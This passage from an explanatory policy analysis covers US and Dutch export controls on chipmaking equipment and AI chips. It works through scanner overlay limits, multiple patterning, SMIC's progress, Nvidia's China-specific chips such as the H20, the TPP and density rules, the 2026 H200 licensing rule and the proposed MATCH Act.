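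The best choice depends on how the buyer gets around the limit. If the danger is that buyers will later remove a cap, controlling the key is much less burdensome than licensing every capped machine, provided that the cap is hard to remove without it. A buyer that can achieve its purpose with the capped machine will never ask for a key, so officials must either know something about the buyer or accept controlling much more ordinary trade. A notification band would give them some of that information with relatively little burden, and it would make a catch-all less dependent on exporters' suspicions.

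## Do technical limits work for chipmaking equipment?

Since 2022, the United States has applied several of these remedies to chipmaking equipment at the same time. It controls some tools by their measured performance and others by the process they carry out. For many of the rest, the controls depend on what the buyer's factory makes.

A chipmaker builds dozens of patterned layers on a wafer. A typical layer needs three kinds of machine. First, a deposition tool coats the wafer with a thin film. A lithography scanner then projects a pattern onto a light-sensitive coating on top of the film, and the factory washes part of the coating away. An etching tool then removes the film wherever the coating no longer protects it. The lowest layers form transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, and the layers above form the wires that connect them.

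The finest patterns come from scanners that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, or millionths of a millimetre). Only the Dutch company ASML makes these scanners, and TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review* notes that the Netherlands prohibits their export to China. Most of the argument is therefore about the next best machines, immersion scanners, which use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light of 193 nm, with water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the pattern.

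### Tools defined by a process

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* added a long series of deposition and etching tools to entry 3B001. One paragraph covers tools designed to make metal contacts, which connect transistors to their wiring, in several steps and chambers. It applies only to tools that, among other conditions, keep the wafer in a high vacuum or an inert gas between steps, treat its surface with a plasma containing hydrogen or ammonia, and deposit tungsten while the wafer is above 100 °C and below 500 °C.

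This temperature range describes the conditions in which the chemistry works. It differs from the 850 °C limit on induction furnaces because a deposition tool that runs hotter isn't a better one. A tool capped at 90 °C would probably be useless, so derating is much less attractive here than it was for motor drives. The entry's weakness is that it covers only the process its drafters had in mind. If a toolmaker develops another way to make the same contact, the drafters have to add another paragraph.

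The entry uses an ordinary threshold for some wet etching tools, covering those that can remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. That ratio matters for the newest transistors, which factories make by stacking layers of the two materials and then etching away the silicon-germanium. At a ratio of 100 to 1, removing 20 nm of silicon-germanium also removes 0.2 nm of silicon. At 20 to 1, it removes 1 nm of silicon, a serious loss from a layer that may be only about 5 nm thick.

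The United States had controlled some etching and deposition tools before. It lifted the controls on one type of etching tool in 2015 because suppliers outside Wassenaar were selling it, and lifted those on deposition tools for similar reasons. The Bureau justified the new etching controls by pointing out that only Wassenaar members supplied the "atomically precise" equipment they cover.

The Bureau also determined that the tools added in 2023 were, with limited exceptions, useful only for logic chips that have non-planar transistors, which rise above the wafer's surface, or that belong to the 16/14 nm or a later generation. (Names such as "14 nm" and "7 nm" identify generations of chips and no longer match any particular measurement.) If the Bureau is right, these entries avoid much of the overlap in the laser example, because a factory making older chips has little use for the tools. But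 the entries separate advanced chips from older ones, and most advanced chips go into civilian products such as phones.

### The 1.50 and 2.40 nm limits

For immersion scanners, the Bureau combined two measurements. The first is resolution, the smallest feature a scanner can print, which the entry calculates as

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength / numerical aperture.

Numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can handle, and in the best immersion scanners it is 1.35. The constant *k* depends on how the factory uses the scanner. The US entry sets it at 0.25, the physical limit for a single exposure, which gives

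0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm.

That meets the entry's condition of 45 nm or less. Wassenaar's list has the same 45 nm limit, but its technical note sets *k* at 0.35. The same scanner then comes out at 50 nm, so Wassenaar's entry does not cover immersion scanners.

The second measurement is overlay, the alignment error between a new pattern and one the scanner has already printed beneath it. The US entry has one band for overlay of 1.50 nm or less and another for above 1.50 nm and up to 2.40 nm.

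| ASML immersion scanner | Overlay band | Dutch licence requirement | US licence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXT:2000i and later models | 1.50 nm or less | From September 2023 | The Dutch rule already covered these exports |
| NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i | Above 1.50 nm, up to 2.40 nm | From September 2024 | From November 2023, if the scanner was for making advanced logic chips |

The Dutch government at first controlled only ASML's newer scanners. The United States also wanted to keep the older ones out of China's advanced factories, but ASML makes them in the Netherlands. US export law normally covers a foreign machine bound for China only if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value. For the 2.40 nm band, the Bureau lowered this threshold to zero, so a single controlled American part brought a scanner under US law.

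For about ten months, ASML needed an American licence to send an NXT:1980i to a Chinese factory making 14 nm logic chips, but no licence to send one to a factory making only 28 nm chips. The zero-per-cent rule did not apply if the exporting country had put the scanner on its own control list. The Netherlands listed it in September 2024, and ASML then applied to the Dutch government instead.

ASML had designed all these scanners before either government set a limit. The governments drew the line between existing products, so ASML didn't build a scanner to fall just outside the limit. ASML specified an overlay of 1.6 nm for the NXT:1980Di and 1.4 nm for the NXT:2000i, a difference of roughly the width of a silicon atom. The line was easy to apply because everyone involved knew which models were on each side.

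### Printing finer patterns than a scanner's limit

An immersion scanner with a resolution of 36 nm can print lines 36 nm wide with gaps of 36 nm, so the pattern repeats every 72 nm. In practice, factories usually keep the repeat distance at about 80 nm or more. A 7 nm-class chip has some patterns that repeat every 40 nm or less, so an immersion scanner cannot print them in one exposure.

Multiple patterning gets around this. In the simplest version, the factory prints and etches lines 80 nm apart, then prints and etches a second set halfway between them. The finished lines are 40 nm apart. Overlay matters because any error in placing the second set makes one gap narrower and the next one wider. If the gaps should be 20 nm, the effect is:

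| Overlay error | Narrower gap | Wider gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 nm | 18.5 nm | 21.5 nm |
| 2.4 nm | 17.6 nm | 22.4 nm |

The larger error makes more chips fail, but many may still work. A factory can also avoid much of the alignment problem by printing one set of lines, depositing a film on their sides and removing the original lines, which leaves two thin walls for every printed line. The thickness of the film then sets much of the spacing, and repeating the process doubles the number of lines again. This method depends heavily on deposition and etching, so a limit on scanners is much weaker if the buyer can get good tools for both.

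Multiple patterning is expensive. Suppose a chip has ten critical layers and each exposure, with its etching, leaves 99 per cent of the chips usable. With one exposure per layer, the factory ends up with

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent

of its chips. With three exposures per layer, it ends up with

0.99³⁰ ≈ 74 per cent.

Each chip also takes three times as much scanner time on those layers, so an hour of scanner time produces only about 27 per cent as many working chips as it would with a single exposure. The factory would need about 3.7 times as many scanners to make up the difference. These figures are invented and ignore differences between the scanners, but they show why the number of machines matters as well as their quality.

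*The US' Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms*, by the policy consultancy Capstone, describes the technique as uneconomic for most chipmakers. It argues that state backing lets Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a large Chinese contract chipmaker, absorb the higher costs and lower yields.

### What SMIC has made

The best public evidence comes from TechInsights, a company that takes chips apart. In 2022, it identified a bitcoin-mining chip that SMIC had made with a 7 nm-class process. In September 2023, it found a more sophisticated 7 nm-class processor from SMIC in Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone. SMIC had no EUV scanners, so it must have used multiple patterning.

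SMIC made both chips before the Dutch controls on immersion scanners took effect in September 2023, so it could have bought all the scanners it needed lawfully and without adjusting anything. The chips therefore don't show that the limits on scanners failed, although people often cite them as proof. They do prove that the earlier strategy of withholding only EUV could not keep Chinese factories from reaching the 7 nm generation.

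Later chips are a better test of the limits, but an imperfect one. In December 2025, TechInsights reported that SMIC had made another Huawei phone processor with a denser process, which TechInsights placed in the 5 nm class but well behind the equivalents from Taiwan and South Korea. SMIC had therefore kept improving for two years after the scanner limits began. However, it could still use the immersion scanners it already had, and the rules did not stop it from learning to use them better.

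The limits may have had more effect on quantity. In June 2025, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler was defending the controls, and outside analysts have given higher estimates. Counts of Huawei's AI chips can also overstate SMIC's output, because some contain parts made in Taiwan. Still, low output would be consistent with multiple patterning, because a factory using it can make an advanced chip long before it can make enough of them cheaply.

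### Controlling what the factory makes

Most tools can make both older and advanced chips, so the United States also has a control based on the factory where the tool will be used. An exporter needs a licence to supply any item under US export law, listed or not, if it knows that the item is for making chips at a Chinese facility that produces "advanced-node" chips. Logic chips count as advanced if they have non-planar transistors or are from the 16/14 nm generation or later. NAND flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off, counts as advanced at 128 layers or more. The Bureau has a separate test for DRAM, a computer's working memory, and revised it in December 2024.

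An exporter that doesn't know whether a facility makes advanced chips still needs a licence for items in the control list's chipmaking categories. Not knowing is therefore less of a defence than it is under most catch-all controls.

Factories that make both older and advanced chips are a difficult case for this rule. Suppose 80 per cent of a building's output is 28 nm chips and the rest is 14 nm chips. The rule covers purchases for the whole building, including a cleaning tool for the 28 nm line. If the two lines were in separate buildings, the company could buy the same tool for the 28 nm building without a licence. The exporter would then have to trust the company not to move the tool or start making more advanced chips in that building. An analyst quoted in DIGITIMES likewise says that once older immersion scanners are in a country, it is hard to stop factories from using them to make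 chips as advanced as 14 nm.

A commenter on the US rules warned the Bureau that some Chinese chipmakers resell tools, or whole production lines, to companies that make military products. The Bureau replied that such transfers already need its authorisation, that toolmakers usually have staff on site, and that Chinese import certificates help officials detect diversion. Regular visits by toolmakers' staff are probably the best of these checks, but they stop when a factory loses its service contract, and regulators often worry most about those factories.

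Exporters asked the Bureau of Industry and Security to name the factories so that they would not have to investigate every customer. The Bureau did this for some companies in December 2024, when it also issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). For certain named companies, the new rules extend to foreign tools that are made with American technology or contain chips that nobody could make without it. Tools exported from some allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, are exempt.

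The Bureau also added eight warning signs, including an order for advanced-node equipment from a factory that supposedly makes only older chips. It clarified that software keys are subject to the same controls as the software or hardware they unlock. It acknowledged that controls calibrated to spare ordinary trade "tend to be more complex than broader controls".

A list of names is easy to check, but a listed company can set up a subsidiary that isn't on it. In September 2025, the Bureau extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the change for a year in November, after a trade agreement with China.

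### How much equipment has China bought?

Chinese buyers still purchase large amounts of chipmaking equipment under the controls. In October 2025, a US House committee on competition with China reported that they had spent $38 billion in 2024 on equipment from the five largest toolmakers: ASML, Tokyo Electron and the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. That was 39 per cent of the five companies' combined sales and 66 per cent more than in 2022, when the US controls began. Most of these purchases appear to have been lawful.

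The increase doesn't show how much of the equipment was used to make advanced chips, because China was also building many factories for older ones. Buyers may also have been stockpiling. *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece in America's AI Export Control*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports stricter controls, argues that China stockpiles equipment whenever allied governments take time to match American rules. Buyers had such an opportunity in the year between the first Dutch controls on immersion scanners and the extension of those controls to older models.

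ASML's sales have since become less dependent on China. AlgeriaTech puts China's share at 33 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2025 and about 20 per cent in 2026. An end to stockpiling and strong demand elsewhere are plausible reasons for the fall. The site attributes it to restrictions on EUV, which is unlikely because ASML was not selling EUV scanners to China even before the fall.

In the multiple-patterning example, a factory made up for weaker scanners by using more of them. A limit on each scanner's overlay does not prevent this, just as the MTOPS limit could not stop buyers from joining many ordinary computers. If regulators are mainly worried about how many advanced chips China can make, the number of scanners it buys matters at least as much as whether their overlay is 1.4 or 1.6 nm.

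### Proposals to control tools by country

ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* notes that the US administration has not substantively updated its controls on chipmaking equipment since December 2024. Members of Congress introduced their own bill, the MATCH Act, in April 2026. Its two main provisions would ban exports of certain "chokepoint" tools to any buyer in China and restrict five named Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls before the United States extended its own law to their companies' tools.

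The bill would replace the two overlay bands with a much simpler rule that covers every immersion scanner. An official can tell whether a scanner uses immersion without measuring anything, and the exporter doesn't need to know what the factory makes. But the ban would also stop sales to factories that only make older chips for cars and household appliances.

The bill's first version also banned tools for cryogenic etching, which cuts deep holes in very cold wafers. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, a Reuters report, says the sponsors removed some restrictions after objections from allies and American technology companies but kept the countrywide limit on immersion scanners.

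Officials could drop a tool from the list, but a June amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require them to explain their method to Congress and certify that the government has no information indicating that the tool is a chokepoint. This would put the burden of proof on whoever wants a tool removed, as CoCom did before its 1990 revision.

Congress then took up the proposal in its annual defence bill. On 8 December 2026, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that the restrictions might be delayed until the following year. Later that day, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a text that the two chambers had negotiated.

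The negotiated text of the US defense authorization bill includes controls on chipmaking equipment, according to *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), a report in the South Korean newspaper 부산일보. The text names immersion scanners and advanced bonding tools, which join chips together in stacks. It exempts existing factories in China if their owners are based outside the countries of concern, which should spare the factories of two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix. The Commerce Department would have 150 days to issue the rules. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Reuters that the equipment controls were weaker than in the original bill. Both chambers of Congress still have to pass the text, and the president has to sign it.

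### The toolmakers' objections

Toolmakers stand to lose a great deal of revenue. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reported in October that the bill put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk. AlgeriaTech cites a Bank of America estimate that a full ban on immersion scanners and related services would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. If China provides 20 per cent of ASML's revenue, the cut would equal nearly three-quarters of its business there.

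American companies had complained about the earlier US rules for a different reason. Many commenters told the Bureau that controls imposed by one country encourage foreign manufacturers to "design out" American parts so that their products no longer fall under US law. The United States would then lose the sales and its control over the products. The Bureau answered that it had focused the rules on specific capabilities and given companies in allied countries more time to adjust. These measures reduce the incentive but don't remove it, and the zero-per-cent rule for scanners probably increased it, since a manufacturer could escape that rule only by removing every controlled American part.

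Supporters of the MATCH Act accept much of this complaint, but they argue that if foreign rivals take over the business American companies give up, those rivals should have to follow the same rules. For example, ChinaTalk reports that Dutch and Japanese companies can still maintain their tools in Chinese factories where American companies cannot. EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026) says the proposal would also restrict support for machines already delivered. Immersion scanners need regular calibration, so such a restriction could gradually reduce the output of scanners that China bought lawfully years ago, which a limit on new exports cannot do.

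The Dutch government objects that the United States has no right to decide what a Dutch company may export. ASML's main practical argument is that a ban would speed up China's development of its own tools, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The bill's Senate sponsors say they want to withhold tools that China cannot build for itself (Senate Democrats, *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*).

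China was trying to build immersion scanners well before this bill. In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing one from a Chinese company. A ban would still strengthen the incentive to build them, because Chinese factories that now prefer ASML's machines would have to buy local ones and help improve them. How much that matters depends on how long a Chinese scanner would take to become reliable enough for mass production. If it takes ten years, a ban could hold back Chinese output for most of that time. If it takes two, ASML would lose the Chinese market and China would be delayed only briefly.

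## What happened when the United States set performance limits for AI chips?

Chinese companies that can't get enough advanced chips from factories at home can try to buy them abroad. Since October 2022, the United States has required licences to sell them the most powerful ones. AI chips carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Developers connect thousands of them to train a model, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Running the finished model for users takes many more chips. The American company Nvidia dominates the market for both uses. After the US issued rules in 2022 and 2023, Nvidia designed new chips for China that fell outside them.

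### The 2022 limits and the A800

The first version of the entry, 3A090, applied only to chips that reached both of two limits. eeNews Europe's *Nvidia hobbles A100 chip to meet US export control rules* gives these as a speed of 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and a transfer rate of 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s). An 8-bit number has eight binary digits, and chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. The transfer rate measures how quickly a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters in training because each chip works on part of the job and has to share its results.

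The limits closely matched the specifications of an existing chip, Nvidia's A100, which performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second and transfers exactly 600 GB/s. In August 2022, US officials had written to Nvidia to require licences for the A100, the newer H100, and any future chip that roughly equalled the A100 on both measures. Nvidia therefore had several weeks' notice of what to change before the rule came out.

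Nvidia responded to the limits with the A800. According to Lenovo Press, which documents Lenovo's servers, the A800 differs from the A100 only in transferring data at 400 GB/s instead of 600 GB/s. The limits covered only chips that reached both the transfer-rate and calculating-speed thresholds, so Nvidia did not have to reduce the calculating speed.

The entry covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). A chip sold with a lower rate was therefore still covered if a customer could restore the full rate by reprogramming it. Nvidia accordingly told Reuters that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the limit. For a furnace with a limiter, the phrase "capable of" leaves unclear whether the furnace is covered if a customer could restore its full performance.

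Nvidia then made the H800 from the H100 in the same way. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China* cites a Chinese industry source who told Reuters that the new chip had about half the H100's transfer rate. The article's inferred rate was 300 GB/s, but the H800 transfers about 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the fastest H100. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, three of China's largest technology companies, were soon using the H800.

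The slower connection slowed these customers' training only slightly if they planned around it. Suppose that in each step of training, a chip calculates for 10 milliseconds and exchanges data for 4 milliseconds at 600 GB/s. At 400 GB/s, the exchange takes 6 milliseconds. If the chip does these one after the other, each step takes 16 milliseconds instead of 14. If it can do both at once, each step takes 10 milliseconds at either rate. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers described scheduling most of the communication during calculation.

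### How the 2023 rule measures a chip

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* dropped the transfer rate from the entry. The Bureau said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips could train AI models almost as well as the controlled ones. It now rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

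MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions, that the chip can perform each second. Data sheets count each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. TPP is therefore the data-sheet speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. A chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers has a TPP of 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts.

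The exporter calculates a chip's TPP from the highest speed that the manufacturer claims, but the Bureau excludes the gain that some chips get from skipping calculations that involve zeros. Nvidia's data sheets often list the speed with this gain included, which is twice as high, so an exporter who used that figure would double the chip's calculated TPP.

One of the new limits, a TPP of 4,800, is the old speed condition in different units (600 × 8 = 4,800). For chips above that speed, the main change was that the Bureau removed the second condition, on connection speed, so Nvidia could no longer take a fast chip outside the entry by slowing its connections.

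The second measure is performance density:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area.

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, includes only processor silicon made with non-planar transistors, the kind found in advanced chips. The Bureau added this measure to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Clusters had allowed a similar workaround under the MTOPS limit on computers.

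Suppose a company splits the A100's design into three equal chips. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and a die of 826 square millimetres, so each chip has a TPP of 1,664 and an area of about 275 square millimetres. Each chip's TPP is far below 4,800, but its performance density (TPP divided by area) is still about 6.0, so the new entry covers it.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
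| a.1 | 4,800 or more | No condition |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| b.1 | 2,400 or more, but less than 4,800 | 1.6 or more, but less than 5.92 |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 or more, but less than 5.92 |

If the company split the design into four chips, each would have a TPP of 1,248 and no paragraph would cover it. The Bureau presumably accepted this because a lower minimum would cover many ordinary processors, and because a buyer of small chips must connect more of them.

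The Bureau treated the chips in paragraph b more leniently. An exporter could send them to a non-military buyer in China without a licence if it notified the Bureau before the first shipment, waited 25 days and received no objection. This resembles the notification band that a regulator could place below a limit, except that officials could object to the export.

The entry also excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has a TPP of about 5,300, so Nvidia made a slightly slower version for China, the RTX 4090D, with a TPP of about 4,700. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites reports that Chinese companies use gaming cards for AI work, so the way a chip is marketed does not always show how it is used.

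### The H20

A month after the rule came out, the press reported that Nvidia had designed another data-centre chip for China, the H20. The table compares it with the earlier chips, using Nvidia's published speeds.

| Chip | 16-bit operations a second | TPP | Die area | Density | Transfer rate | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | 600 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
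| A800 | 312 trillion | 4,992 | 826 mm² | 6.0 | 400 GB/s | Outside | Covered |
| H100 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 900 GB/s | Covered | Covered |
| H800 | 989 trillion | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | 400 GB/s | Outside | Covered |
| H20 | 148 trillion | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | 900 GB/s | Outside | Outside |

The H20's TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368. It avoids paragraph b.1 by 32 points, because the 2,400 limit corresponds to 150 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Paragraph b.2 has a lower TPP limit, which the H20 exceeds, so its status there depends on density:

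2,368 / 814 ≈ 2.9.

That is below 3.2, so the H20 is outside b.2 as well. The calculation assumes that the H20 uses a full H100 die with much of its circuitry disabled, as analysts generally believe. Disabled silicon still counts towards the area. A chip of the same speed on a die of 740 square millimetres or less would have had a density of at least 3.2 and would have been covered.

The density limit therefore makes a lawful chip wasteful. An H20 contains as much advanced silicon as an H100 but has only 15 per cent of its calculating speed, whereas the H800 had matched the H100's speed.

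Nvidia planned two smaller chips alongside the H20, and these stayed just under other limits in the entry. The L20 has a density of about 3.1, against a limit of 3.2, and the L2 has a TPP of about 1,540, against a limit of 1,600. All three chips were within 4 per cent of a limit, much like the motor drives bunched at 599 Hz.

### Why a slow chip was good at running models

The rule did not cover memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read from its own memory. The H20, the chip for China, had more bandwidth than the H100 (about 4,000 GB/s compared with about 3,350) and more memory (96 gigabytes compared with the H100's usual 80).

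A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. For each token, a model of the simplest kind has to read all its weights from memory and perform about two operations with each one. Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored as 8-bit numbers that fill 70 gigabytes. On an H20, one token requires

reading: 70 / 4,000 = 0.0175 seconds

calculating: 140 billion / 296 trillion ≈ 0.0005 seconds.

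In this task, the H20 spends nearly all its time waiting for data from memory, so faster calculation would hardly help. The H100 calculates almost seven times as fast but is slower here because it takes longer, about 0.021 seconds, to read the same weights.

The H100's advantage appears when it serves many users at once. The chip can read the weights once and use them for every user's next token, but it has to calculate for each user separately. If it reads and calculates at the same time, the slower task determines the overall speed.

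| Users served at once | H20, total tokens a second | H100, total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 16 | 910 | 770 |
| 256 | 2,100 | 12,000 |

These figures are upper limits because they ignore the memory each conversation needs, but they show the pattern. The H20 also falls behind the H100 when a model reads a long prompt, because the model can process many of the prompt's tokens together, so the time depends mainly on calculating speed. The H20 would take about 4.7 seconds to read a prompt of 10,000 tokens, and the H100 would take about 0.7 seconds. Training also depends mainly on calculating speed.

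A regulator worried about training therefore had some reason to measure only calculating speed. But memory has become the bottleneck more often as chips have improved. In *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) find that 16-bit calculating speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took about 3.3 to 3.4 years to double. Developers also began to release models that write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so generating tokens became a larger share of the work.

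In December 2024, the Bureau set a bandwidth limit for advanced memory sold separately. The limit did not apply to memory already packaged with a processor, so it did not cover the H20.

### The licence requirement for the H20

In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to send China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or transfer rate. The government imposed this requirement by letter and did not change the published limits in 3A090.

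Like a catch-all control, a letter can restrict a product that is below every limit on the list, and it takes effect immediately. It also gives other manufacturers no new figure to design around. But they can't tell from reading the rule whether it would apply to them.

Nvidia reported $4.6 billion of H20 sales in the quarter when the letter arrived, and a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. The administration reversed its decision three months after stopping the sales (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, President Trump said that Nvidia would pay the government 15 per cent of its H20 revenue from China. By then, Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the chip.

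On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that the United States would also allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X in exchange for a 25 per cent fee, according to a legal analysis on JD Supra. The H200 combines the H100's processor with faster memory. In eight months, the government went from stopping sales of a chip with a TPP of 2,368 to offering licences for one with a TPP of 15,824.

### The 2026 rule on H200-class chips

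The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into effect on 15 January. It set the limits at a TPP of less than 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth of less than 6,500 GB/s. A chip below both limits still needs a licence, but officials consider each application on its merits instead of presuming they will refuse it.

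The limits fell between the specifications of chips then on sale. The H200 has a memory bandwidth of about 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so it only just qualifies. Nvidia's B200, from the newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits, with a TPP of about 36,000 and a memory bandwidth of 8,000 GB/s.

The new rule also limits memory bandwidth, and a chip that exceeds either limit does not qualify for the more favourable review. In 2022, Nvidia could avoid the controls by reducing only one of two measures, but under the new rule the manufacturer of a chip like the B200 would have to reduce both to qualify.

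The conditions also leave little room for versions made specially for China. The chip must have been on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule. Shipments to China, measured by total TPP, may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. A chip made only for China has no American sales, so its limit would be zero.

If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s in the United States, it could apply to send up to 500,000 to China. Those 500,000 chips would have the combined computing speed of about 3.3 million H20s, so the volume limit matters at least as much as the limit on each chip's performance.

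An independent American laboratory has to choose and test a sample from every shipment before it leaves the United States, checking the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, memory size and transfer rate against the license application. This is a much stronger check than in the Toshiba case, where officials relied on the exporter's description. The test can't show who will use the chips, so the exporter also has to describe how the buyer will screen its customers and keep military users out. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the presumption of denial still applies to shipments of the same chips to China from other countries.

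Kessler, the Bureau's head, argued in its press release that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". In this view, Chinese developers who use American chips also build their software around them, and the revenue helps American companies stay ahead. But the sales also give China much more computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the change could narrow the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios are consistent with comparing a leading chip, with a TPP of about 56,000, first with the H20 and then with the H200. The gap may not narrow that far, because the government can still refuse each H200 licence.

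### H200 sales and the position in December 2026

Few H200s reached China at first. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported in July that Kessler had told Congress there had been "minimal exports". The Chinese government was also restricting the chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

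In November, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cited three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Other agencies sometimes objected, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). When a rule lets officials decide each case, the same numerical limits can lead to very different amounts of trade.

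Congress is now trying to limit that discretion. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the annual defence bill would ban sales of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, in addition to its controls on chipmaking equipment. The bill would also make companies track their chips to combat smuggling, and require licences for remote access. Faisal (2026) notes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the administration still allows sales of the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell, case by case. The limits of January 2026 stand unless the bill becomes law.

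### Did the 2023 rule end lawful redesign?

The 2023 rule largely closed off lawful redesign of chips for training. Before the rule, a Chinese company could lawfully buy an H800, which calculated as fast as an H100. Afterwards, the best new data-centre chip that Nvidia could sell it without a licence had 15 per cent of that speed. One reading of this history is that buyers who wanted powerful chips then turned to smugglers.

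But the H20 was itself a lawful redesign, and its sales reached $4.6 billion in one quarter. The rule meant that a redesigned chip had to give up much more calculating speed, so Nvidia concentrated on the performance that remained unregulated. The letter of April 2025, rather than the rule, stopped the H20. The January 2026 rule then removed much of the reason to design chips for China by tying exports to chips already on sale in the United States.

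Smuggling was already happening before redesign became harder. Gupta and colleagues cite Reuters reporting from 2023 on Chinese sellers who obtained restricted chips as surplus stock or through companies abroad. The Bureau was already concerned about diversion in October 2023, when it extended the licence requirement to many more countries. The October 2023 rule probably increased smuggling, because buyers who could previously get an H800 lawfully had little reason to pay extra for a smuggled H100. This is an inference from buyers' incentives, since nobody has comparable counts from before and after the rule.

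### The argument from Tencent's H20s

Gupta and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that hardware limits are futile because better software lets developers train excellent models on the chips that remain available. Their main example is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 and said it had trained on H20s. It performed about as well as the best openly available models on several tests.

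They also examined the training code. It uses communication software that works only with Nvidia chips, a 16-bit number format that Nvidia introduced with the A100's generation, and a method of exchanging data that Nvidia reserves for data-centre chips. These features fit the H20, A100 and H100 equally well, so the evidence that Tencent used H20s is its own statement. That statement seems credible, because Tencent openly named the restricted A100 in connection with another model, and it could have bought A100s lawfully before the controls.

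If Tencent's statement is accurate, a Chinese company can train a strong model on chips that were outside every published limit. How much more this cost Tencent is a separate question. Training takes roughly six operations for each active weight and each token of text. Hunyuan-Large uses 52 billion weights at a time, and Tencent trained it on about 7 trillion tokens, so the total is

6 × 52 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

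Suppose Tencent had 5,000 chips running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The training would take about 85 days with H20s and about 13 with H100s. Tencent could also finish in 85 days with about 750 H100s. The real difference may be smaller, because the H20's fast memory and connections should help it run closer to its maximum. But the H20 has only 15 per cent of the H100's 16-bit speed, so the difference is probably not as small as Gupta and colleagues suggest when they put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance.

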